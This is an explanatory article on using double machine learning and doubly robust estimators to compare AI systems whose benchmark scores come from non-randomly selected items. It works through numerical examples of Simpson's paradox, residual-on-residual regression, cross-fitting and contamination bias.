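# Double machine learning for comparing AI systems tested on non-randomly chosen benchmark items

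## Why scores on differently chosen items cannot be compared directly

Double machine learning is a statistical method for estimating a single quantity, such as the effect of a drug or the gap between two AI systems, from data in which many other things also influence the outcome. It trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict who received which treatment, then bases its estimate on what the two models leave unexplained. Econometricians developed it for data in which treatments were not randomly assigned, and AI testing often produces such data. A benchmark is a list of questions or tasks, called items. Two systems often have scores on different items of the same benchmark because a developer published only some results, a model declined to answer, or users took different kinds of work to each system.

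A hypothetical benchmark has 200 items, 100 easy and 100 hard. Each item goes to either system A or system B, which earns a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Items | A answered | A right | A's average | B answered | B right | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 | 0.900 | 20 | 19 | 0.950 |
| Hard | 40 | 16 | 0.400 | 60 | 36 | 0.600 |
| All | 120 | 88 | 0.733 | 80 | 55 | 0.688 |

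A's raw average is 0.046 higher than B's, even though B did better on both the easy items and the hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because two thirds of A's items were easy, compared with a quarter of B's.

A's raw lead of 0.046 is the sum of two parts, −0.100 and 0.146. The first is the difference in performance on A's mix of items, where A averaged 0.733 and B, at its success rates, would average 0.833. The second is the difference between that 0.833 and the 0.688 B averaged on its own items, which reflects only how much easier A's items were.

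A larger benchmark would not remove this bias. With 200,000 items split in the same proportions, the raw lead would still be about 0.046, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in deployed systems. A router, a program that directs each user query to one of several models, may send the harder queries to the larger model, so the logged averages understate how good that model is.

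### Potential scores and the target quantity

Correcting the comparison requires a notation for scores that nobody observed. Each item has two potential scores: Y(A), the score A gets if A answers it, and Y(B), the score B gets if B answers it. For an easy item that went to A, the data contain Y(A) and not Y(B). Write D = 1 if the item went to A and D = 0 if it went to B; this is the assignment. The observed score is then

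Y = D·Y(A) + (1 − D)·Y(B).

The example has 400 potential scores and the table draws on 200 of them. (A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The potential score then refers to a single run, and averages over items absorb the variation.)

The target quantity is the number that the comparison should estimate, and it must be defined for a stated set of items. Over all 200 items, it is the average of Y(A) − Y(B). A trails by 0.05 on easy items and by 0.20 on hard ones, and each kind makes up half the list, so the average gap is −0.125. The gap is −0.100 over the 120 items that A answered and −0.1625 over the 80 that B answered, because a larger share of B's items were hard. Each figure is a valid answer to a different question, and for a buyer who needs help only with hard tasks, the relevant gap is −0.20. B leads on all of these sets, but if each system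 led on one kind of item, the choice of set could determine which system scored higher.

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) stress in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* that double machine learning is useful only once the analyst has defined the quantity to be estimated and understood the assumptions that link it to the data.

These figures also leave out the uncertainty in the observed success rates. B's average on easy items is based on 20 answers, and one more wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.90, the same as A's.

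### Ignorable selection and overlap

Filling in the missing half of the potential scores depends on item features, written X, which are facts recorded about an item before either system answered it. In the example, the only feature is whether the item is easy or hard. A real benchmark might include topic, length, or the share of other systems that solved the item. The selection probability m(X), known in statistics as the propensity score, is the probability that an item with features X goes to A. In the example, it is 0.8 for easy items and 0.4 for hard ones.

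Ignorable selection means that, among items with the same recorded features, which system was tested on an item is unrelated to how the two systems would score on it. In symbols, (Y(A), Y(B)) is independent of D given X. Under this assumption, B's score of 19 out of 20 on easy items can be used to estimate how it would score on the 80 easy items it was not tested on. The gap of −0.125 depends on this estimate and on similar ones for the other three combinations of system and difficulty.

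Comparing the systems only on hard items can still mislead, and the scores would not show it. Suppose the hard items are a mix of moderately hard and very hard ones, but nobody recorded which are which. Both systems solve 80% of the moderately hard items and 30% of the very hard ones, so they are equally good on hard items. A was tested on 8 moderately hard and 32 very hard items, for an expected 6.4 + 9.6 = 16 right. B was tested on 36 and 24, for an expected 28.8 + 7.2 = 36 right. These totals match the table. No calculation on the 200 scores can distinguish this case from one in which B is better on hard items. We could distinguish them only if we knew how the items were chosen for each system or had a richer set of item features.

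The missing feature may belong to the reader rather than the item. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates that model's summaries more generously. A log of documents and ratings does not record the reader's taste.

The other condition, overlap, is that every kind of item must have some chance of going to each system, so m(X) must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The example satisfies this with 0.8 and 0.4. If all 100 easy items had gone to A, there would be no evidence of how B performs on them. B's rate on easy items could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap over the full list could be anything from −0.15 to +0.35. A statistical model would still produce a number in that range, but the number would come from the model's assumptions about easy items, not from observed scores.

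Overlap can also exist technically but be too weak to support a reliable comparison. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base, written by AI coding agents. It compares those that carry a "Co-Authored-By" line with those that do not, adjusting for the agent, the type of task, the size of the change, the number of commits and the activity of the repository. Whether a pull request carries the line depends heavily on which agent wrote it, so many selection probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Dropping cases with probabilities outside 0.01 to 0.99 left 36,599 pull requests. The estimated gap between the two groups changed sign as the cut-off changed, and every confidence interval included zero. The paper rightly does not interpret the gap as a causal effect.

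### Two data layouts

In the running example, each item goes to one system, so a row of data holds the item's features, its assignment D and one score. Usage logs often have this structure. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design that has it too, in which two language models respond to a person's prompt, a random draw decides which response the person sees, and the person rates that response. If the draw is a fair coin flip, m(X) is one half for every prompt, and ignorable selection and overlap both hold by design.

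The other layout starts from a common list of items, with each system scored on only some of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls the table of scores a response matrix, with systems as rows and items as columns. Each system has its own observation indicator R, which is 1 where its score is present and 0 where it is missing, and its own selection probability π(X). The analyst estimates each system's average score over the whole list and subtracts one from the other.

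The 200-item example fits this layout too. A is missing 80 scores and B is missing 120. On easy items, π is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B; on hard items, it is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Each pair sums to one only because each item went to exactly one system. If somebody later ran B on ten of A's hard items, those ten would have two scores each, and D could no longer describe them because it records only one system per item. A response matrix can represent these items, as well as items that neither system answered.

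Two systems can be compared directly on items that both were tested on, but the result applies only to the kind of item that tends to have both scores. For example, LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of programming-contest problems that grows over time. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, its matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full, because older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Whether a score is missing is therefore related to capability, since newer models tend to be more capable. The latest problems also have a selection probability of zero for an older model, which violates the overlap assumption. A comparison with that model must either be limited to the problems it was tested on or rely on an assumption about how it would have done on the rest.

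Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) use this second layout in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* to study chatbot conversations, many of which users never rate. Their "missing at random" assumption combines the two conditions: given the recorded features, whether a conversation is rated is independent of what its rating would be, and every conversation has a positive chance of being rated.

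### Who chooses the items

How much an analyst can know about the selection probabilities depends largely on who chose the items. An evaluator who draws a subset to save money, or uses an adaptive test that picks each new item based on the answers so far, can usually write the probabilities down. A developer may publish only the results it likes, so *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats results missing from public benchmark tables as missing not at random. A model may decline an item for reasons that may well be related to whether it would have answered correctly. A user takes a task to the system that seems likely to handle it, often because of past experience that isn't recorded in any log.

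### When to run both systems instead

If both systems can run on all the items, it is better to run them. Every item then has a score from each system, so the gap between the systems is the average of the per-item differences, and the evaluator needs no assumption about selection. For a few hundred automatically graded questions, this will usually be less work than arguing about the adjustment.

Sometimes it is impossible to test both systems on the same items. A provider may have withdrawn the older system, so no new scores can be collected. The items or their answers may also be private. For example, the Stanford collection lists SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, as a benchmark whose makers withhold the answers. Unpublished results can also prevent the statistical adjustment, which needs a score for each item, because many leaderboards publish only an average. Of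 the 84 benchmarks in the Stanford collection, 69 come with full item-by-item results.

When people do the grading, cost is the usual obstacle to scoring every response. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which a language model rates every response and human reviewers rate only some. In principle, an evaluator could pay for the missing human scores.

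Work done for real users is harder to repeat. Jin and Syrgkanis separate producing an output from judging it. An analyst who has stored a user's prompt and documents can run another model on them, but someone must still rate the new answer, and the original user is no longer available. Assigning models to users at random would allow a fair comparison, but such experiments stay small because overriding users' preferences is costly and disruptive.

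### Where the method comes from

The older root is regression. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, studied a model that in the present notation reads

Y = θD + g(X) + U,

where θ is the gap of interest, g is an unknown function of the item features and U is noise. Economists call the model partially linear, because D enters as a simple multiple while g may take almost any shape. An estimate of a free-form g improves only slowly as data accumulate. Robinson constructed an estimator of θ whose error nevertheless shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. It removes from both Y and D the part that X predicts and regresses one remainder on the other.

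The approach also has origins in the statistics of missing data. The doubly robust estimator combines a model of the scores with a model of selection and is consistent if either model is right. Zeng and colleagues trace it to papers by James Robins and co-authors from 1994 and 1999.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, including Robins, brought these lines together. When machine learning is used to estimate functions such as g(X) and m(X), called nuisance functions, the errors affect the estimate of θ. To address this, the paper combined estimating equations that small nuisance errors barely affect with cross-fitting, which predicts each observation from models trained on other observations. Neither technique was new. Ahrens and colleagues date the first to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1959 and list uses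 of sample splitting from 1978 onwards. The 2016 paper showed that combining them lets an analyst use random forests, neural networks and similar tools and still report a valid confidence interval.

AI evaluation research has so far mainly used doubly robust methods. Zeng and colleagues extend them to ratings that cluster by user. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is one of the methods that use a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of machine ratings. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of the 200 items. Its procedure, DMLRank, ranks language models from pairwise human preferences and includes the probability that each pair of models is selected for each prompt.

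As of December 2026, no paper appears to have applied Robinson's residual-on-residual estimator to benchmark items, and the survey of causal methods by Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues still lists double machine learning for model rankings among its research opportunities. Evidence on how the estimator behaves has to come from statistical theory and from other fields. For instance, *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (Naimi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to study vegetable intake and preeclampsia in 7,923 pregnancies, and tested it on simulated samples of 500. The mathematics is the same for patients and test questions, but benchmark samples are often smaller. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has 89 items, and the cybersecurity benchmark CyBench has 40.

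## Residualising both the score and the assignment

Robinson's partially linear model describes the 200-item comparison with two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Here g(X) is B's expected score on an item with features X, and V is the part of the assignment that the item features do not predict. The model uses a single number, θ, for A's lead over B, so it assumes that the gap is the same on every kind of item. Scores of 0 and 1 rarely fit that assumption. If B solves 95% of easy items, A can lead by at most 0.05 on them, however large its lead elsewhere. In the example, A trails by 0.05 on easy items and by 0.20 on hard ones. When the gaps differ, the estimate can still be interpreted as a weighted average of them.

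The difficulty is that nobody knows g. Let ℓ(X) = E[Y | X] be the expected score on an item with features X, whichever system answered it. Taking the average of the first equation for a given X yields ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation leaves

Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + U.

The unknown g has dropped out. The two residuals are related by a straight line through the origin, and its slope is θ. Least squares estimates that slope as

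θ̂ = Σ(D − m(X))(Y − ℓ(X)) / Σ(D − m(X))²,

with both sums running over all the items. This is the residual-on-residual estimator.

### The algorithm

In practice ℓ and m are also unknown, and the analyst estimates them by machine learning:

1. Split the items at random into K folds of about equal size. Five or ten folds are common.
2. For each fold, train two models on the items in the other folds. One predicts the score Y from the item features, without being told which system answered. The other predicts the assignment D from the same features.
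3. Apply both models to the items in the held-out fold and compute the two residuals for each item.
4. Once every fold has had its turn, pool the residuals and compute θ̂ from the formula above.

Both models are fitted to ordinary prediction problems, so any learning method that predicts well can be used. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant that estimates the effect separately in each fold and averages the K estimates. This variant and the pooled version agree in large samples. Pooling is safer when there are few items per fold, because a fold in which D − m(X) happens to vary little can produce an extreme estimate when used separately.

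Difficulty is the only feature of the 200 items, so simple averages can replace machine learning. The two systems together solved 91 of the 100 easy items and 52 of the 100 hard ones, so ℓ is 0.91 for easy items and 0.52 for hard ones. The selection probability m is 0.8 for easy items and 0.4 for hard ones.

| Items | Number | D − m | Average Y − ℓ | Sum of products | Sum of (D − m)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
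| Easy, A | 80 | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.16 | 3.2 |
| Easy, B | 20 | −0.8 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 12.8 |
| Hard, A | 40 | 0.6 | −0.12 | −2.88 | 14.4 |
| Hard, B | 60 | −0.4 | 0.08 | −1.92 | 9.6 |
| All | 200 | | | −5.60 | 40.0 |

The estimate is −5.6/40 = −0.140, so A's raw lead of 0.046 has become a deficit of 0.140. B's 20 easy items account for most of the easy items' share of the last column, because the features predict those assignments worst.

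These averages use all 200 items, which breaks the rule in step 2, but this doesn't change the estimate here. Leaving each item out of its own average would multiply every score and assignment residual in the table by 100/99. The factor cancels, so θ̂ would still be exactly −0.140.

### What each residual contributes

Adjusting for the selection probability alone can remove the imbalance. Suppose the 100 easy items consisted of 60 history questions and 40 geography questions, and A received 80% of each. A would have 48 history and 32 geography questions, and B would have 12 and 8. Both systems' easy items would be 60% history, so ignoring topic would not bias the comparison, even if the history questions were much harder. In general, once m(X) is fixed, the rest of X does not help predict which system got the item. An analyst with fifty item features can therefore, in principle, balance the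 two sets of items on all fifty by adjusting for one number.

*Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) gives the regression version of this argument. With the correct m, the residual D − m(X) averages zero within every kind of item, so it is uncorrelated with anything that depends only on the features, including B's expected score. The sum in the numerator would therefore still be −5.6 if raw scores replaced the score residuals.

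Subtracting ℓ(X) is still worthwhile because it removes the variation in scores that comes from some items being easier than others. That variation would otherwise add noise to the estimate, since chance can give one system a slightly easier set of items than m(X) implies. Subtracting ℓ(X) also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the estimated m.

Residualising only the score underestimates the size of the gap between the two systems. Subtracting the expected score for each item's difficulty, ℓ(X), leaves A with an average residual of −5.6/120 = −0.047 and B with 5.6/80 = 0.070, a gap of −0.117. This is too small because ℓ(X) contains part of the gap. A answered 80% of the easy items, so the average score on those items is mostly A's, and subtracting it removes some of the difference the analyst wanted to measure.

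The gap of −0.117 equals −5.6/48, where 48 is the sum of squared deviations of D from its overall average of 0.6. The item features predict 8 of that 48. The score residual no longer contains the part of the scores that those features predict, so dividing by the full 48 understates the size of the gap by a sixth.

### Orthogonality and the size of the bias

Estimates of ℓ and m contain errors, some of them deliberate. Many learning methods use regularisation, which pulls predictions towards the average to avoid fitting noise. The effect of these errors on θ̂ depends on which equation the analyst solves.

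Write Δm(X) and Δℓ(X) for the errors in the two estimated functions, each the estimate minus the truth. Suppose the models were trained on other items, so the errors are unrelated to the chance part of this item's score and assignment. In a large sample, the numerator of θ̂, per item, approaches

E[(D − m − Δm)(Y − ℓ − Δℓ)] = θE[(D − m)²] + E[ΔmΔℓ].

Multiplying out the left side also produces two cross terms, one pairing D − m with Δℓ and the other pairing Y − ℓ with Δm. Both are zero, because each true residual averages zero within every kind of item and the errors are constant within a kind. The denominator approaches E[(D − m)²] + E[Δm²] for the same reason. Dividing and subtracting θ gives

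bias = (E[ΔmΔℓ] − θE[Δm²]) / (E[(D − m)²] + E[Δm²]).

Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors. If both errors are a tenth as large, the bias is roughly a hundredth as large. This property, called orthogonality, means that small errors in the nuisance functions leave the estimate unchanged to first order.

A more obvious approach, which lacks this property, is to estimate g, subtract it from the scores and regress the result on D itself. This amounts to solving ΣD(Y − g(X) − θD) = 0. Ahrens and colleagues compare the two equations by differentiating each with respect to the nuisance functions. The derivative is zero for the residual-on-residual equation but −E[Δg(X)D] for the naive one, where Δg is the error in g. This is generally not zero when assignment depends on the features. Error in g therefore passes directly into the naive estimate. For example, if the estimated g is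 too low on easy items and A was assigned most of them, A will look better than it is.

In the example, the naive equation with a correct g estimates the gap over A's own items, −0.100. The residual-on-residual equation estimates −0.140. The table gives each equation's bias relative to its own target when the learner pulls its predictions towards an average, so that the estimated functions lose part of the difference between easy and hard items. That average is 0.688 for g (B's overall score), 0.6 for m and 0.715 for ℓ.

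| Part of the easy–hard difference lost | Bias, naive equation | Bias, residual-on-residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| 100% | 0.146 | 0.186 |

The last row shows the result of ignoring difficulty altogether. Then Δm is −0.2 on easy items and +0.2 on hard ones, Δℓ is −0.195 and +0.195, and the formula gives (0.039 + 0.0056)/0.24 = 0.186. Adding this to −0.140 returns the raw gap of +0.046, as it should, and the naive equation gives the same result. At 50%, θ̂ is −0.087, which has the right sign but understates A's deficit by more than a third. Orthogonality helps a great deal when the nuisance functions are nearly right, but the benefit shrinks to very little as their errors become large.

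The bias is zero if m is exact, however bad ℓ is. An exact ℓ is not enough, because the term −θE[Δm²] remains if m is wrong. Setting m to 0.6 for every item while keeping ℓ correct gives a bias of 0.0056/0.24 = 0.023 and an estimate of −0.117, the same estimate as residualising only the score.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also give an estimator whose bias, under the partially linear model, depends only on the product of the errors in m and g, so the bias vanishes if either is right. This estimator replaces ℓ with g in the numerator and replaces one of the two D − m(X) factors in the denominator with D. However, g is harder to learn than ℓ because the analyst first has to separate it from θ, for example by alternating between a random forest for g and least squares for θ.

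For a confidence interval to be valid, the bias in θ̂ must shrink faster than its statistical error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. This holds if the typical errors in both ℓ and m shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 items, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, which equals 1/√n.

This requirement is modest, but a given learner is not guaranteed to meet it. Ahrens and colleagues note that the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, meets it when only a few features matter. They also note that many of the theoretical guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings. If the score depends on many features in an arbitrary way, no known method is accurate enough.

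### Cross-fitting

The bias formula assumed that neither model was trained on the item whose residual it helps to compute. A flexible model often partly memorises its training data. Suppose the score model does this, and each prediction of Y moves a fifth of the way from the true ℓ(X) to the item's own score. Every score residual then shrinks by a fifth, and θ̂ shrinks from −0.140 to −0.112, even though the predictions appear more accurate. If only the assignment model memorises, the assignment residuals shrink instead, and θ̂ becomes too large in magnitude.

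More data does not always fix this problem. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an artificial learner that moves each prediction towards the observed outcome by a fraction that shrinks as the sample grows, but slightly more slowly than 1/√n. The learner predicts extremely well by the usual standards, yet the bias it causes grows relative to the standard error as the sample grows. In their simulation, estimates that used the full sample for both training and estimation were centred well below the true value. Training on each half of the data and estimating on the other half removed the bias and left the spread about the same.

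Cross-fitting uses each half in turn, rather than simply setting some data aside, so every item contributes to the final sum and also helps train the models for the other folds.

The folds must be close to independent for this to work. In a study of job postings on an online labour platform, Ahrens and colleagues put all the postings by one recruiter into the same fold. The benchmark equivalent would be to put questions about the same passage, or generated from the same template, into the same fold. Otherwise the model could predict a held-out item's score from a near-copy in the training data.

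### Simulation evidence

Ahrens and colleagues measure what orthogonality and cross-fitting each contribute, using simulations based on data from 9,915 US households. They study how eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, affects household financial assets. They estimate from the real data how eligibility and assets depend on age, income, education and other characteristics, then use those estimates to generate 10,000 artificial datasets in which the true average effect is known to be about $6,889. In every case, they estimate the nuisance functions with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and they use ten folds when cross-fitting.

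The study compares three estimators. Regression adjustment predicts each household's assets with and without eligibility and averages the difference. Inverse weighting divides each observed outcome by the probability of the household's actual eligibility status. The doubly robust estimator combines these two methods and is the only one of the three with an orthogonal estimating equation. Coverage is the share of artificial datasets in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

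| Estimator | Orthogonal | Cross-fitting | Bias ($) | Standard deviation ($) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | Yes | 47 | 627 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust | Yes | No | 142 | 619 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | No | Yes | 595 | 606 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | No | 644 | 605 | 81.5% |
| Inverse weighting | No | Yes | 756 | 842 | 85.1% |
| Inverse weighting | No | No | 747 | 837 | 85.3% |

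Orthogonality mattered more than cross-fitting here. Without orthogonality, the bias was about 9% to 11% of the true effect, and cross-fitting hardly changed it. The coverage figures for the four non-orthogonal versions are too favourable, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which an analyst with a single dataset would not know. With intervals built the same way, the doubly robust estimator without cross-fitting reaches 94.5% coverage, so its shortfall in the table came mostly from standard errors that were too small rather than from the bias of $142.

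A second simulation by the same authors isolates the effect of cross-fitting. It has 1,000 observations and 200 candidate instruments, which are variables that shift the treatment and affect the outcome only through it. Only six of them carry any signal. The true effect is zero, and every estimator uses an orthogonal equation. Boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, gave an average estimate of 0.37 without cross-fitting, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero. Cross-fitting matters most when a learner has many features and few observations, which makes the data easy to memorise. A benchmark of a few hundred items with long text descriptions could easily meet both conditions.

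These simulations test the two ingredients that the residual-on-residual estimator shares with other estimators, but not the estimator itself, since the first targets an average effect and the second an instrumental-variable coefficient. Chernozhukov and colleagues did simulate the partially linear model, with random forests for the nuisance functions. Their orthogonal estimator was approximately unbiased, while the naive estimates were far from the true value even though g was a smooth function of only a few variables.

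### Choosing folds and learners

Cross-fitting makes the estimate depend on a random split, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with new splits and report the median. In an application to 656 households, Ahrens and colleagues found that one estimate ranged from 3,204 to 3,486 across five splits, a spread of about 30% of its standard error. They suggest using more folds for small samples, so that each model trains on more of the data.

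The choice of learner can matter far more than the split. In the job-postings study, the same authors used the residual-on-residual approach on 258,352 observations to estimate the relation between pay and how quickly a job was filled. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The cross-fitted residuals showed which of these to believe, because they measure prediction error on data not used to train the learner. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% of the variation in the outcome on held-out data and about 74% of the variation in pay. Their estimates all lay between −0.061 and −0.040. The neural networks explained less than 4% of the variation in the outcome.

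An analyst comparing two AI systems should therefore check how well the score model and the assignment model predict on held-out items before looking at θ̂. If the assignment model predicts poorly, it may be a bad model, or the items may have been assigned almost at random, in which case there is little imbalance to remove.

### What the estimate averages when the gap varies

Let τ(X) be the gap between A and B on items with features X. When it varies, the estimator does not weight all items equally. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues trace the general result for a single treatment to work by Joshua Angrist in 1998. In the present notation it is

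θ = E[m(X)(1 − m(X))τ(X)] / E[m(X)(1 − m(X))].

The factor m(1 − m) is the variance of the assignment among items with the same features. It appears because only items whose assignment could have gone either way provide a comparison. It is largest, at 0.25, when each system is equally likely to get the item. It falls to 0.09 when m is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when m is 0.99.

In the example, the factor is 0.16 for easy items and 0.24 for hard ones, so easy items receive 40% of the weight and hard items 60%. The estimate is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.140. Each kind makes up half the benchmark, so the gap over the whole benchmark is −0.125. The two figures would agree if a coin flip had decided every assignment.

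The weights can also change which system comes out ahead. If A led by 0.10 on easy items and trailed by 0.08 on hard ones, it would be ahead by 0.010 on the whole list but behind by 0.008 as measured by θ. Two evaluators with the same systems and items could then report different winners because they assigned the items differently.

A failure of overlap is a more serious problem. If all the easy items had gone to A, m(1 − m) would be zero for them and they would drop out of the estimate. θ̂ would then be −0.20, the gap on hard items alone. The output would not show that half the benchmark had been dropped, so the analyst would have to list the weights for each kind of item to see it.

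The weights are still reasonable to use because they are never negative, so θ has the right sign if one system is better on every kind of item. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also give a second reason. They prove that no other weighted average of the gaps can be estimated more precisely, provided the chance variation in scores is the same for both systems and all kinds of item. Right-or-wrong scores meet that condition only roughly, since their variance is 0.09 where a system solves 90% of items and 0.24 where it solves 40%.

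The weights also suit an operator who routes queries to A or B and is deciding whether to raise the log odds of choosing A by the same small amount for every query. The share of each kind of query going to A would rise in proportion to m(1 − m), so θ is the average change in score per query moved from B to A.

### Three or more systems

Leaderboards usually compare many systems. The original double machine learning paper notes that the method extends to several treatments by adding an assignment equation for each. For systems A and C, both measured against B, the model becomes

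Y = θ_A·D_A + θ_C·D_C + g(X) + U,

where D_A is 1 if the item went to A and D_C is 1 if it went to C. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this natural extension has a flaw. If the gaps vary between kinds of item, A's coefficient mixes A's own gap with C's. They call this contamination bias, and it remains even when the item features account fully for how items were assigned.

Their example has two schools that assign pupils to small classes, classes with a teaching aide or ordinary classes. The same assignment shares can describe a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard items, divided among systems A, B and C. System A gets 5% of the easy items, B gets 50% and C gets 45%. For the hard items, the shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. Suppose every system solves 90% of the easy items, but A and B solve 40% of the hard items and C solves 80%.

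A and B are equally good on every item, yet the regression gives A a coefficient of −0.187. The model fits only one gap for C across easy and hard items, and that gap is too small to explain C's success on the hard ones. The fitted baseline for hard items therefore rises to about 0.61, far above B's true rate of 0.40, and B has too few hard items to keep it lower. Nine tenths of A's items are hard, so the regression gives A a negative coefficient, which brings its predicted scores closer to its observed scores.

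The contamination comes from the assignment. An item that went to C cannot also have gone to A, so its probability of having gone to A is zero whatever its features. A model of A's assignment that adds a term for C to a function of the features cannot represent this, so the residual for A's assignment stays correlated with C's assignment within each kind of item. Here the correlation is positive on easy items and negative on hard ones. A's coefficient therefore includes C's gap over B, with weights of +0.934 on easy items and −0.934 on hard ones. These weights always average zero, so the contamination disappears if C's gap over B is the same for every kind of item. It also disappears if the assignment shares do not vary with the features.

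Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three remedies. The first estimates each system's average score over the full list of items, for instance by letting each system's gap vary with the item features or by using a doubly robust estimator. This average is the most natural quantity to estimate, but the estimate becomes imprecise when some systems rarely receive some kinds of item.

The second compares one pair at a time. To compare A with B, the analyst discards C's items and runs the two-system estimator on the rest. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that an item goes to A and to B, the weight for each kind of item is p_A·p_B/(p_A + p_B). No third system is present, so contamination is impossible, but each pair has its own weights, so results for different pairs may be inconsistent.

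The third remedy gives every pair the same weights. With equal interest in all pairs, the weight for each kind of item is proportional to 1/(1/p_A + 1/p_B + 1/p_C), which is small if any system rarely receives that kind. The analyst divides this weight by the probability that the item went to the system that answered it, then compares weighted averages. Applied to the three systems, the methods give:

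| Gap | One regression | Pair at a time | Common weights | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −0.187 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C − B | 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.251 | 0.200 |
| C − A | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.251 | 0.200 |

That remedy suits a single comparison better than a ranking, as the pairwise results show. A and B tie, but C leads A by 0.333 and B by 0.103, because C is compared with A mostly on hard items and with B mostly on easy ones. For a leaderboard, common weights or full-list averages are better.

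How often contamination matters in practice depends on how strongly assignment varies with the features. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies and found significant bias in two of the three observational studies and in none of the six randomised experiments. One of the experiments, Project STAR in Tennessee, randomised children within schools to the same three types of class. Among 5,868 kindergarten pupils, the regression estimate of the benefit of a small class was 5.36 percentile points, of which contamination accounted for only 0.16. The effects varied widely between schools, but the contamination weights varied little and were almost unrelated to the effects. The bias could have reached about 1.7 points if the effects had been related to the weights in the worst possible way.

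Benchmark results that developers or users selected resemble the observational studies more than the experiments, because a system's chance of receiving an item may differ greatly between kinds of item. The accompanying software package, multe, estimates the contamination in a given regression and computes the alternatives.

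## Estimating scores on the items a system did not answer

The residual-on-residual estimate of −0.140 is weighted towards hard items. To estimate the average gap over the whole list, which is −0.125, an evaluator can instead estimate each system's average score on all 200 items, including those it did not answer, and subtract one average from the other. This calculation uses the layout in which each system has its own observation indicator R and selection probability π(X).

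For one system, let μ(X) be its expected score on an item with features X. The analyst computes

μ(X) + (R/π(X))·(Y − μ(X))

for every item on the list and takes the average. The first term is a predicted score, which exists whether or not the system answered. The difference Y − μ(X) is the error of that prediction. It is visible only where R = 1, and where R = 0 the whole correction is zero. Dividing by π(X) makes each answered item stand in for the unanswered ones like it. If B answered a fifth of the easy items, each of them represents five. The average correction therefore estimates how far off the predictions are over the full list, and adding it removes that error. Statisticians call this the doubly robust estimator, or augmented inverse-probability weighting.

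In the example, the predicted scores are the observed success rates: 0.9 and 0.4 for A on easy and hard items, and 0.95 and 0.6 for B. Each item then contributes one of these values:

| Result on the item | A, easy | A, hard | B, easy | B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not answered | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| Right | 1.025 | 1.900 | 1.200 | 1.267 |
| Wrong | −0.225 | −0.600 | −3.800 | −0.400 |

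A got 72 easy items right and 8 wrong, and did not answer 20, so its easy items sum to 73.8 − 1.8 + 18 = 90. Its hard items sum to 30.4 − 14.4 + 24 = 40. A's average is 130/200 = 0.650, B's is 155/200 = 0.775, and the gap is −0.125. (The corrections cancel here, because success rates computed from the same answers leave residuals that sum to zero. Predictions from a machine-learning model rarely do.)

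To get the standard error, the analyst subtracts B's contribution from A's on each item and divides the standard deviation of the 200 differences by √200. This gives 0.058 and a 95% interval of about −0.24 to −0.01. B's single wrong answer on an easy item accounts for about a sixth of the estimated variance, because it represents five items. This calculation treats the items as independent. If several share a passage or a user, the analyst should add up the contributions within each group before computing the variance. Zeng and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is valid in large samples even if the groups grow with the dataset, as long as no group becomes too large a share of it.

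### Prediction alone and weighting alone

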